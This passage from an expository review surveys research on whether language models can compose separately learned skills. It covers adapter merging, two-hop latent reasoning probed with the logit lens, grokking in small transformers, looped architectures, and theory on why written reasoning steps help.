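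Writing out the intermediate step did not reliably help. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then produced "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". It applied both operations in the second step, although only the swap remained.

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps, writing each example of a single operation as a chain with a gap. An example of swapping had question marks for step 1, "Sad Less #" for step 2 and "Less Sad" for step 3. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, this format raised average accuracy in 11 of the 12 models compared with ordinary prompts. Mistral 8x7B's average rose from 71 to 88 percent, but only to 78 percent when the intermediate steps had no labels. The labels added information about routing, by showing where in the chain each skill belonged, but no new examples of swapping or opposites.

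The theoretical part of the paper shows how much seeing intermediate results could reduce the number of examples an ideal learner needs. Suppose a chain has T steps, each of which is one of H possible functions. A learner that sees only inputs and final outputs must choose among Hᵀ chains, and the number of examples it needs grows with T ln H. If it sees the intermediate results and knows which step each example belongs to, the number grows only with ln H + ln T. With 25 functions and four steps, these quantities are about 12.9 and 4.6.

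The harm from single-skill examples is also not inherent in transformers. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained models on sequences that present two simple exponential tasks before a double exponential. The models could use the simple tasks to solve the combined one, even without an example of it. However, their training had given them practice in learning from parts, so their success does not show that an ordinary language model can do the same.

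### Merging separately trained skills

Another approach is to train each skill separately and then combine the weight changes. This usually involves LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, ΔW = BAᵀ, where A and B are narrow matrices. The addition, called an adapter, takes little storage and is easy to share. If two adapters work together without training on the combined task, whatever connects them must come from the original network and the separately trained skills.

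Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, trained one adapter on mathematics and another on programming, then merged them in Llama-7B as

ΔW = α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ,

with separate values of α₁ and α₂ for each layer. They learned these values from a small sample of the two original datasets. The test was GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, which the model had to solve by writing a program. The original model solved 5.9 percent, the programming adapter 8.0 percent, the mathematics adapter 14.2 percent and the merged model 21.1 percent. Training one adapter on both datasets gave 18.8 percent.

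Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have combined the skills. The two adapters add at most 2.1 and 8.3 percentage points of newly solved problems, so together they could account for about 16 percent. Assuming neither adapter lost the ability to solve any problem the original model could, the merged model solved another 5 percent that neither adapter solved. However, the evaluation appears to have used prompts with eight worked examples of turning a mathematics problem into a program, so the merged model had help finding the combination. In a further test with three skills, all the merging methods did worse than training on mixed data.

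Most research on merging tests whether a model keeps its separate skills, not whether it can chain them. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026), for example, defines "composability" as how well each skill survives or improves. (In this literature, a task vector is a difference in weights, not activations.) Even whether a skill survives can be hard to measure. According to *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), a merged model can pass a test in one prompt format while the interference between its parts remains.

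Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, argue that merging adapters generally does not produce composition. They prove that if one adapter changes a fact about a person's spouse and another changes a fact about where someone lives, a one-layer transformer with both adapters added does not correctly answer where the spouse lives. The question partly activates both changes, so the output is a mixture of two answers. A one-layer model cannot do a second lookup after the first, so we can infer little about deeper networks from the proof.

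They tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One adapter learned who was married to whom, with real names but false pairings, and the other learned where the spouses lived. With the two adapters combined, the models named the right residence in 1 to 9 percent of cases, even when prompts asked for intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues then trained both adapters further on data about invented people, which included written two-step solutions. Accuracy on the original people rose to between 74 and 95 percent. It stayed below 12 percent when the data lacked the written steps, and was also much lower when only one adapter received the data.

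The additional data did not have to contain the tested combination. In another version, the adapters were trained on chains that paired each relation with a different one, such as a spouse and the spouse's place of study. Five of the six models still reached 82 to 92 percent, and the smallest reached 43 percent. The adapters needed training in using their facts within a written chain, and this training carried over to a new pair of relations.

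Chen and colleagues also question the evidence from GSM-Hard, because it mainly changes the numbers in familiar problems. They merged adapters trained on easier word problems and tested the result on problems with additional clauses. A general model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 5 to at most 10 percent, but a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from 68 percent to 34 or 27 percent, depending on the method. The fall may have little to do with composition, since the training solutions were in ordinary language and may have suppressed the model's tendency to solve problems with code.

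The experiment with spouses and residences is easier to interpret because the prompts asked for written steps, so a model could have named the spouse first and then looked up the residence. The model's failure suggests that it could retrieve the facts stored in the adapters in the format of their training questions, but not in the middle of a longer answer.

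## Does a model that answers a two-step question at once really take two steps?

A model that must answer immediately cannot write out an intermediate step, so any such step has to happen inside the network. Researchers usually study this with two-hop questions, which link two facts through an entity called the bridge. For example, one can find the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* by first identifying the director, Martin Scorsese (the bridge), and then recalling that he was born in 1942. A model that answers "1942" may have taken both steps, or it may have learned to go directly from the film to the year.

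### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of composed questions that a model answers wrong, counting only those for which it gets each step right separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks. These covered facts about films, books, parks and companies, as well as translated antonyms, arithmetic (adding 10 and doubling the result), reversing a shortened word, and naming a colour after rotating its hue. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers but did not name the steps. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed in 20 to 100 percent of the cases where it could do every step.

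On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 percent in the 405-billion-parameter version. Most of the drop came among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter one. The gap was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. But o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so its smaller gap isn't evidence that it was better at composing in a single forward pass.

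Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of inferring the combined task from examples, not just from carrying it out. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

### Looking for the bridge

To find out how the models reached their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens takes the final matrix, U, which normally converts only the last state into token scores, and applies it to the state h after an earlier layer ℓ, as if that layer were the last:

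scores at layer ℓ = U h(ℓ).

Suppose the model has to translate the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. If "authentic" scores highly in the middle layers and "auténtico" at the end, the model appears to have found the antonym first. To measure how strongly this intermediate answer, or bridge, was present, Khandelwal and Pavlick calculated the reciprocal of its rank in each layer, which is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0.1 for the tenth, and took the highest value.

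In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the results fell into two groups. Nearly every correct answer to the antonym task showed the bridge, and almost none to the film task did. In 82 percent of examples across all the tasks analysed, an intermediate result either ranked first or second (a value of at least 0.5) or never reached the top ten (a value below 0.1). The traces differed even between similar tasks, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

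The lens can miss a bridge that the network uses, because it reads only what the final matrix would turn into a token. It also identifies each entity by its first token. For an antonym that is often the whole word, but for Martin Scorsese it may be only "Martin", which would be an odd way to store a particular director. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results when they inserted a state into another prompt and observed which token the model predicted. This makes it less likely that the lens missed a director the model had represented, but does not rule it out.

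Finding the bridge does not prove that the network uses it. "Authentic" could appear because it is associated with "bogus", while other components produce the answer without using it. The bridge's presence also explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), and in several tasks the bridge was clearly visible even when the final answer was wrong.

### Changing the bridge

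A better test is to change the bridge and see whether the answer changes with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with pairs of tasks that share a first step, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it into either Spanish or German. They took the state in which the bridge was most visible in a run of one task and copied it into a run of the other.

For example, the German run might start from "philosophical", whose antonym is "practical", and the Spanish run from "bogus". If the state copied from the German run carries "practical" and later layers use it, the Spanish run should shift towards "práctico". Neither run would have produced that word by itself, so it can only come from combining the German run's bridge with the Spanish run's target language.

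The answers shifted slightly in this direction. On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the answer that matched the new bridge rose by 0.20. The score of the German answer ("praktisch" in the example) rose by 0.24, so the copied state must also have contained either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The intervention is good evidence that the antonym plays a causal role. But it also disrupted much of the model's other processing, so it is hard to say how much the original answer depended on the bridge.

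The effects were smaller for questions about a product's manufacturer, but they were still larger where the bridge had been visible than where it had not. In arithmetic, copying in a state from another problem mainly made the model give that problem's final answer. For arithmetic problems, then, a visible intermediate number is not yet evidence that the model calculates in two steps.

### When a direct mapping is available

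Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the bridge when the whole task is easy to represent in one step. Each input token enters the network as a vector, and each output token has a vector in the final matrix. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector v to the input's vector brings it close to the answer's:

vector(x) + v ≈ vector(g(f(x))).

They estimated v from 100 examples per task and tested it on the rest. The better v worked on a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge. The r² across tasks was 0.65, and it averaged 0.66 over the five models they tested.

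This correlation is striking for such a simple measure, but it rests on about a dozen tasks in the main model and fell to 0.30 with the second decoding method. Closeness is also a weak standard. If the vectors for different years resemble one another, a fixed v could bring every film close to the right region without distinguishing 1942 from 1943, and the network would still need some other way to pick the year.

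A model can also learn a direct mapping from the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without finding the year, because her name and "United States" often occur together. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could still combine the facts in 80 percent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year.

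The wording of the prompt may also matter. Some other studies state the relations in the prompt, as in "the mother of the singer of", whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly had the model infer them from examples to avoid favouring the two-step route. The same model might process a question about a film's director differently if the prompt mentioned a director.

Invented facts allow a cleaner test because no text from pretraining can connect them to an answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could then combine an invented fact with one they knew from pretraining, without writing any steps. Since the training did not include the combined answer, they must have connected the new fact to existing knowledge. They failed when both facts were invented, even though they had learned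 each one.

By contrast, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that, in the mainstream models they fine-tuned, correct two-hop answers consistently coincided with a direct association between the subject and the answer. The two findings are compatible if models use different mechanisms for different questions. A direct association might also develop alongside a two-step route.

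### Which comes first, the bridge or the answer?

If a model works through the steps in sequence, the bridge should appear in earlier layers than the answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this, with the two steps taking place in different layers and at different token positions. When they copied states from later layers back into earlier ones, some wrong answers were corrected, which suggested that the bridge had formed too late for the remaining layers to use it. Khandelwal and Pavlick built on this work. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small networks trained from scratch on two-hop questions can show the same order, with the bridge appearing first and the answer in the upper layers.

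In longer chains, the answer can appear before the bridge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. They inserted hidden states from these questions into another prompt and recorded the earliest layer from which the model could name each entity. When Llama 3 answered two-hop questions correctly, the bridge appeared around layer 5 at the subject's position and the answer around layer 10 at the end of the question. With four hops, the final answer appeared around layer 4, slightly before the first bridge.

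Liu and colleagues conclude that the models do not always resolve the hops one by one. In their account, early layers recall many possible entities, including likely answers, and attention in later layers selects among them. An early answer may reflect little more than the wording of the question, since a question about a capital already narrows the possibilities. To test whether this early recall matters, they disrupted the early-layer states at the end of the question. In GPT-J, this did more harm than disrupting the subject's position. In Llama 3, it had much less effect, and disrupting the subject's position did more harm. Early recall therefore seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

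The inversion did not occur with two hops, so it does not overturn the evidence for a two-step route in the antonym task. But Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the fact needed for the first hop. The first step cannot have been necessary for at least those questions.

### How far newer models have come

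In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had newer models immediately answer questions that combined unlikely pairs of facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by adding 1900 to the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Some of the failures happened because the model did not know one of the facts, so these figures do not give the compositionality gap.

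The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300. This filler contains no intermediate results, but it gives the network more token positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent and Opus 4 got 17 percent. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted answers that came with visible reasoning as wrong, and notes a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.)

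Combining facts in sequence was much harder than in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as a composer's age at death and a count of symphonies, with 86 percent accuracy. When it had to name the element with that atomic number, accuracy fell to 7 percent. Yet it followed chains of two or three lookups perfectly when the prompt supplied a table for each step and repeated the material. It could evidently connect steps in a single pass, but had trouble when it also had to recall the facts.

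GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes considerably further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning …*, Subramani (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new prompts. One question starts from a city and goes to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the question longer by describing the city indirectly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

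| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

The test was informal, but the questions are so contrived that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The decline with longer descriptions also fits a model that has to work through more steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a separate test of up to ten chained lookups, against 63 percent for GPT-5.5.

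However, Astra may use the same layers more than once in its "single pass". *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers …* (Raschka, 2026) discusses press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its states through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka considers it likely. A looped transformer could find the first fact and then rerun the layers that store the second, so it would not need another copy of the second fact in later layers to answer a two-step question.

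Ordinary pretraining seems to produce the ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Only the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, began to do better than chance, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

The same pretrained model can thus answer one question by connecting steps it already has and another by using a learned direct mapping, and both methods can give the right answer. If training raises a model's accuracy on two-hop questions, we cannot tell from the improvement alone which method the training strengthened.

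## Why can a network know both steps and still fail to chain them in one pass?

Researchers study this failure by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they know which facts a model has seen alone and which in combination. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that composition can require something new in the weights, because a standard transformer often has to store a fact a second time before it can use that fact as the second step.

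### A circuit with two lookups

Wang and colleagues, who found such second copies, generated 40,000 facts that linked 2,000 entities through 200 relations. The facts were given as symbols, but one might stand for "Alice's boss is Bob" or "Bob's city is Paris". The training data included every fact, along with two-hop questions such as (Alice, boss, city), whose answer is "Paris". These questions drew on only 95 percent of the facts, so the other 5 percent appeared in training only on their own.

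The 8-layer model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about practised facts, but after about 50 times as much training it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. Accuracy on questions about isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from an altered question and recorded how often the answer changed. They also read the states with the logit lens. For (Alice, boss, city), the layers up to 5 look up Alice's boss and store the result, "Bob", at the position of "boss". At the position of "city", these layers only keep the relation. The remaining layers combine "Bob" with "city" to look up "Paris".

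The bridge was already visible at layer 5 when the model had only memorised its training questions. Its influence on the answer grew sharply over the rest of training, so the model learned the second lookup late.

The model may have stopped relying on memorised answers because doing two lookups takes less storage. In one version, training included 273,600 two-hop questions. Memorising their answers along with the facts takes 313,600 entries, while storing each fact once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, as two lookups require, takes at most 80,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, pushes the model towards the smaller solution. Stronger weight decay and more two-hop questions per fact both made the model generalise sooner, as this account predicts. With 18 questions per practised fact, the model answered 96.7 percent of new questions correctly before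 it had finished fitting its training data.

The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. Suppose "Bob's city is Paris" is isolated. When the model processes this fact alone, "Bob" and "city" are both in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve "Paris" and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Nothing in training makes the upper layers store the fact. In the two-hop question, "Bob" becomes available only around layer 5, after the layers that store his city have run, and the later layers don't contain it. Wang and colleagues checked that layer 5 held the right bridge and relation for isolated facts too, so the first step had not failed.

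A second task supports this explanation. When models compared two entities by an attribute such as age, they looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. No fact had to be available in the upper layers, and the models succeeded on isolated facts too.

### How many times does a model store each fact?

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested whether models keep a second copy of each fact by measuring how much they can store. Earlier work had found that well-trained transformers hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If answering two-hop questions requires storing every fact twice, a model of a given size should hold only about half as many facts.

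A dataset might describe 1,000 people, each linked to others by 17 relations such as "mother" and "boss". Identifying one person takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so storing the 17,000 facts takes about 170,000 bits. There are 17 × 17 × 1,000 = 289,000 two-hop questions. The comparison below of the three ways to answer them excludes the bits needed to store the names.

| How the model answers | Entries | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
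|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used twice | 17,000 | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of each fact | 34,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorised | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

A network could chain the two steps by running the same lookup twice, but a standard transformer cannot do this in a single pass. Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. They used each model's errors to estimate how much it had stored under three assumptions about how it stored the facts. Assuming two copies of the facts gave estimates far closer to the figure of 2 bits per parameter than the other assumptions did. When models wrote out the intermediate step, the estimates approached those for a single copy.

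However, the fit is rough. Models trained only on single facts stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, so the benchmark is uncertain. A trained decoder also recovered the bridge no better from models that seemed to use two lookups than from models that had memorised their answers.

Tests on new questions are more convincing. Johnston and colleagues trained models on all the single facts but left particular people, relations or facts out of one position in the two-hop training questions. Models that answered directly failed after every omission. They succeeded only when both facts had appeared in the right positions and just the combination was new. This would happen if a model stored facts separately for each position, and each store contained only the facts that training questions had required there.

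A model with enough room for two copies may still fail to learn them. With 4 relations instead of 17, some small models used up their capacity on memorised two-hop answers. They never learned the single facts properly and could not answer new questions.

### Why a new fact can come first but not second

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were isolated. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also tested questions that paired an isolated fact with a practised one. After long training, its 8-layer model could answer these questions when the isolated fact came first, but never when it came second.

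To test whether position was responsible, researchers removed some facts from the second position in every training question but left them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed one of those facts in the second position, while its performance on other questions did not change. The more often a fact appeared in the second position during training, the sooner the model could use it there.

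The asymmetry arises because a transformer computes each token's state only from that token and the ones before it. The state at "boss" is therefore the same in the single fact (Alice, boss) and in the question (Alice, boss, city), so learning the single fact trains the lookup that the first step needs. The second step shares no such state, because "city" follows "Bob" in the single fact but "boss" in the question.

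Johnston and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer even in the first position. The wording of their questions may explain this. A model can answer "What was Alice's boss?" by looking up "Bob" at the question mark, so it can learn the fact without retrieving "Bob" at the word "boss", where a two-hop question might require it.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model may be unable to use a bridge even when the logit lens can recover it. During the memorisation stage, the lens recovered the bridge from practised facts 92 percent of the time, but the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. Later, when the model could use practised facts but not isolated ones as first steps, the lens still recovered the bridge from isolated facts 81 percent of the time.

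Accuracy improved as the states for the same entity became more alike, whichever fact had produced them. The model learned to use isolated facts as first steps when they made up 20 percent of all facts, but not when they made up 50 or 70 percent.

### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

A network may therefore fail to chain two known facts for either of two reasons. The second fact may be stored where the layers that perform the second lookup cannot access it, in which case the model has to learn another copy. Or the fact may be accessible, but the bridge arrives in a form that the second lookup cannot use, in which case a better connection would be enough. Experiments can distinguish these explanations by supplying the fact or changing the form of the bridge.

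*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that the upper layers of 8-layer models play little part in looking up single facts. Preventing layers 6 to 8 from reading "Bob" made little difference when the model answered (Bob, city), but preventing them from reading the bridge in a two-hop question reduced accuracy almost to zero.

Further training then taught the isolated facts directly to layers 6 to 8. These layers received the layer-5 states that normally represent "Bob" and "city", rather than the tokens themselves, and were trained to output "Paris". This training included no two-hop questions about isolated facts, but accuracy on such questions rose substantially. The same route from the first lookup to the second could therefore work for new facts once the upper layers had learned each one.

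This training presented the bridge in the form that the first lookup produces, so it could not show whether that form would be an obstacle without such training. Two other versions fed facts to the upper four layers as token embeddings, the vectors that normally enter the first layer. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly.

| Training | Isolated fact first | Isolated fact second | Both isolated |
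|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Standard, with all facts also fed to the upper layers | about 6 | almost 100 | about 4 |
| Facts fed to the lower and upper layers separately | 25 | high | 15 |
| Lower and upper layers share weights | 97 | 97 | 84 |

With the facts in the upper layers, the second step almost always worked after a practised first step. But the extra training disrupted the use of isolated facts as first steps. If the two steps succeed independently, 6 percent on one and almost 100 percent on the other should give about 6 percent on questions that need both, which is close to the 4 percent observed. The remaining errors on these questions thus seem to come from the bridge and not from a missing second fact. (For models with shared weights, another comparison in the same work gives lower figures of 80 percent in the first column and 60 percent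 in the third.)

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, made isolated facts usable by changing only the training data. They showed the model each single fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which put "Bob" and "city" in the positions of the two relations in a two-hop question. On a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions about isolated facts, but on a graph of the original size, accuracy was still below 100 percent when training ended.

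Practice in the right position was not enough by itself. The model could combine the isolated facts only when the practised facts also appeared in the new format, presumably because the practised facts connected that format to the two-hop questions. Without two-hop questions in training, the model failed on both practised and isolated facts. Venuto and Venuto measured accuracy but did not trace the circuit, so their experiment does not show directly that the upper layers gained a second copy. A standard transformer would need one if it used the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

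### Using the same layers twice

Wang and colleagues removed the need for a second copy by sharing weights between the first four layers and the last four. The model then learned to answer questions about isolated facts, but it did so much more slowly than for practised ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested looped transformers on a graph of the same size, passing the states through the same four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the model failed completely to combine isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs, or runs through the training data, and with four passes it took about 2,000.

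An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as four layers run twice, found the bridge for isolated facts but never the final answer. The looped models' improvement therefore came from sharing weights, not extra depth. In those models, chaining requires only a connection from one pass to the next.

Recurrence from one token to the next does not seem to have the same effect. *Physics of Language Models* reports that several hybrids of attention and recurrent layers all failed to answer two-hop questions reliably.

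### When the model has the fact but cannot use the bridge

Looping makes every fact available to the second step, so any remaining failure must have another cause. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a looped model to test whether the form of the bridge matters. They created two graphs of 500 entities each, with the same relations but no shared entities. The model learned all the facts in both graphs but saw two-hop questions about only one.

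After 3,000 epochs, the network answered 71.1 percent of new questions about the first graph and 8.3 percent about the second. It could recall every individual fact in one pass. On two-hop questions about either graph, it assigned the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after the first pass, so all the information needed to answer should have been available to the second pass.

However, the state that represented the bridge differed considerably from the bridge's token embedding, which is what the layers receive when they look up a single fact. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.27 for the second graph. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the state h between the two passes:

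h ← (1 − α)h + αe,

where e is the rescaled embedding of the token that the model considered most likely at that point. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent, and with α at about 0.5 it approached 100 percent. No weights changed, so the model already had both lookups and lacked only a bridge in a form that the second could read. Fu and colleagues then built a similar step into the architecture, and the resulting models learned the task almost perfectly.

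Kohli and colleagues' models probably did not need this help because the isolated facts involved the same entities as the practised ones. "Bob" could have been the bridge in other training questions, which would have taught the model to represent him in a usable form. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, no entity in the second graph had ever been a bridge.

Evidence from pretrained models also suggests that storing facts in the right layers is not always enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to store the first facts in earlier layers and the second facts in later ones by updating only some layers at each stage of training. The models still could not combine two invented facts. Even without this selective training, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50 percent if order were the only problem.

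For other questions, the problem does seem to be where the fact is stored. Venuto and Venuto report that Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers by copying later states back into earlier layers. The earlier layers could apparently use the bridge in those cases.

### Teaching the model to recognise the bridge

Lin and colleagues argue that learning single facts gives a model no reason to connect "Bob" as an output with "Bob" as an input. To test this, they took the model's state for (Alice, boss) and inserted it in place of "Bob" in (Bob, city). The model could not produce "Paris". To make bridges like "Bob" readable as inputs, they then added training examples that map each bridge to itself, such as "Bob" → "Bob", and called this an identity bridge. When there was only one possible first relation, models trained with these examples answered nearly all two-hop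 questions, although their training included none.

However, a one-layer model that simply adds up the contributions of its input tokens also succeeded. If W(x) is the list of scores that token x gives to every possible answer, the output is

W(Alice) + W(boss) + W(city).

This sum has no intermediate step for looking up anything about Bob. But training favours solutions in which different tokens share patterns of scores. "Bob" must raise the scores of both "Bob" and "Paris", and "Alice" must raise the score of "Bob", so "Alice" comes to raise the score of "Paris" as well. "City" then raises the scores of all the cities. For a simple version of the task, Lin and colleagues prove that the sum gives the right answer with the identity bridge and a wrong one without it.

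The identity bridge can therefore create a direct mapping from "Alice" to "Paris" that looks like composition. This mapping becomes less useful when Alice has several first relations, because "Alice" then maps to several answers. Accuracy fell in the one-layer model, a standard GPT-2 model and three more recent designs as the number of first relations rose from one to nine.

Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights largely restored accuracy. They also brought the states for (Alice, boss) closer to those for "Bob", so these models may have come nearer to taking two steps. Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on a harder task, with 20 relations that could appear in either position. Their model was trained without any two-hop questions and answered none correctly.

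### Late generalisation without a visible bridge

If a model starts answering new questions correctly late in training, that does not prove it has formed a two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* compares transformers with shared weights under different training data. With ordinary data, the model fitted its training questions after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the bridge (the answer to the first step) became visible for isolated facts, and accuracy levelled off after about 1 million.

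Adding two-hop questions that used the isolated facts in both positions removed the need for the long delay. Within 300,000 steps, the bridge entity was visible through the logit lens for every correct answer. When the added questions used these facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but correct answers did not depend on the bridge being visible. Grokking can therefore occur without the two-hop circuit, unless the logit lens missed the bridge.

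The models also differed when they learned 2,000 new facts through fine-tuning. A model with a visible bridge could immediately use a new fact as the first step and an old one as the second. When the new fact came second, it found the bridge but needed much longer training or many more examples to reach the answer. The model without a visible bridge memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

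The failure in the second position is surprising because the two steps share weights, so a new fact should be available to both. The form of the bridge could again be the obstacle. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to look up a new fact from the token "Bob" but not from the state that represents Bob partway through a question. Replacing that state with the token's embedding, as Fu and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

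## Does writing out the steps remove the need for new machinery?

A looped transformer can chain isolated facts because the second lookup runs through the same layers as the first. An ordinary transformer gets a similar benefit when it writes an intermediate result as text, since every new token starts another pass through all the layers. This suggests that chain-of-thought composes two skills, f and g, outside the weights, with the model computing f(x), writing it, reading it back as ordinary input and applying the g it already had.

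### Two passes through the same layers

Suppose a model doubles letters (g) in layers 5 to 8, reverses strings (f) in layers 10 to 14, and has to find g(f("abc")). Assume each string is a single token. In one pass, "cba" is ready at layer 14, but the doubling layers have already run, so the model would need a second copy of g above layer 14.

If the model can write out the step, the first pass only has to produce "cba" as its output token. In the second pass, "cba" enters at the first layer, reaches layers 5 to 8 like any other input, and comes out as "ccbbaa". So one copy of g is enough, whether g comes first or second in the problem.

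Writing out the bridge also helps with its form, because a written token always has its normal embedding. The bridge's form was the obstacle in the looped model that Fu and colleagues studied. But "cba" now appears in the middle of an answer, and a model trained on g only in isolation may not apply it there. The adapters that stored facts about spouses and residences failed in this situation, even when prompts asked for written steps.

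### What written steps make possible

The theoretical case rests on Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, not the circuits that researchers look for inside a model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute whatever a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the paper's construction, the model writes the output of one gate per step. To evaluate "x₂ and not x₁", it first writes the value of "not x₁". In the next pass, attention retrieves this value and x₂, and the MLP block combines them. Each written result becomes input to the first layer, so the same layers can compute gate after gate.

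Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The proof still holds if the transformer writes out steps but their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing. To test whether written steps help only by providing more information during training, they trained other models to predict the partial results at earlier positions without using them as input. On problems that complexity theorists believe are inherently serial, models that used their written steps as input did better than these models, especially when they had few layers.

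Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound on how large a network with a given number of layers must be to compose functions. In their task, the prompt specifies L functions, and each function after the first takes the previous result as part of its input. For a network with L layers to solve this task, its size must grow as a power of the prompt's length. Much smaller networks suffice if they have one more layer, or if they have a single layer and write out the steps. However, the bound is too weak to explain why a large model fails to chain two functions in one pass. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, it excludes only networks in which the number of heads, times the dimension of each head, times the bits of precision, is at most about 1.06, and no real network is that small.

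These theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, not whether training would produce those weights. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the weights also contain the whole program. Each position's encoding specifies the next gate and the two earlier values it takes as inputs. The text stores the intermediate results, but the network still controls the sequence of steps.

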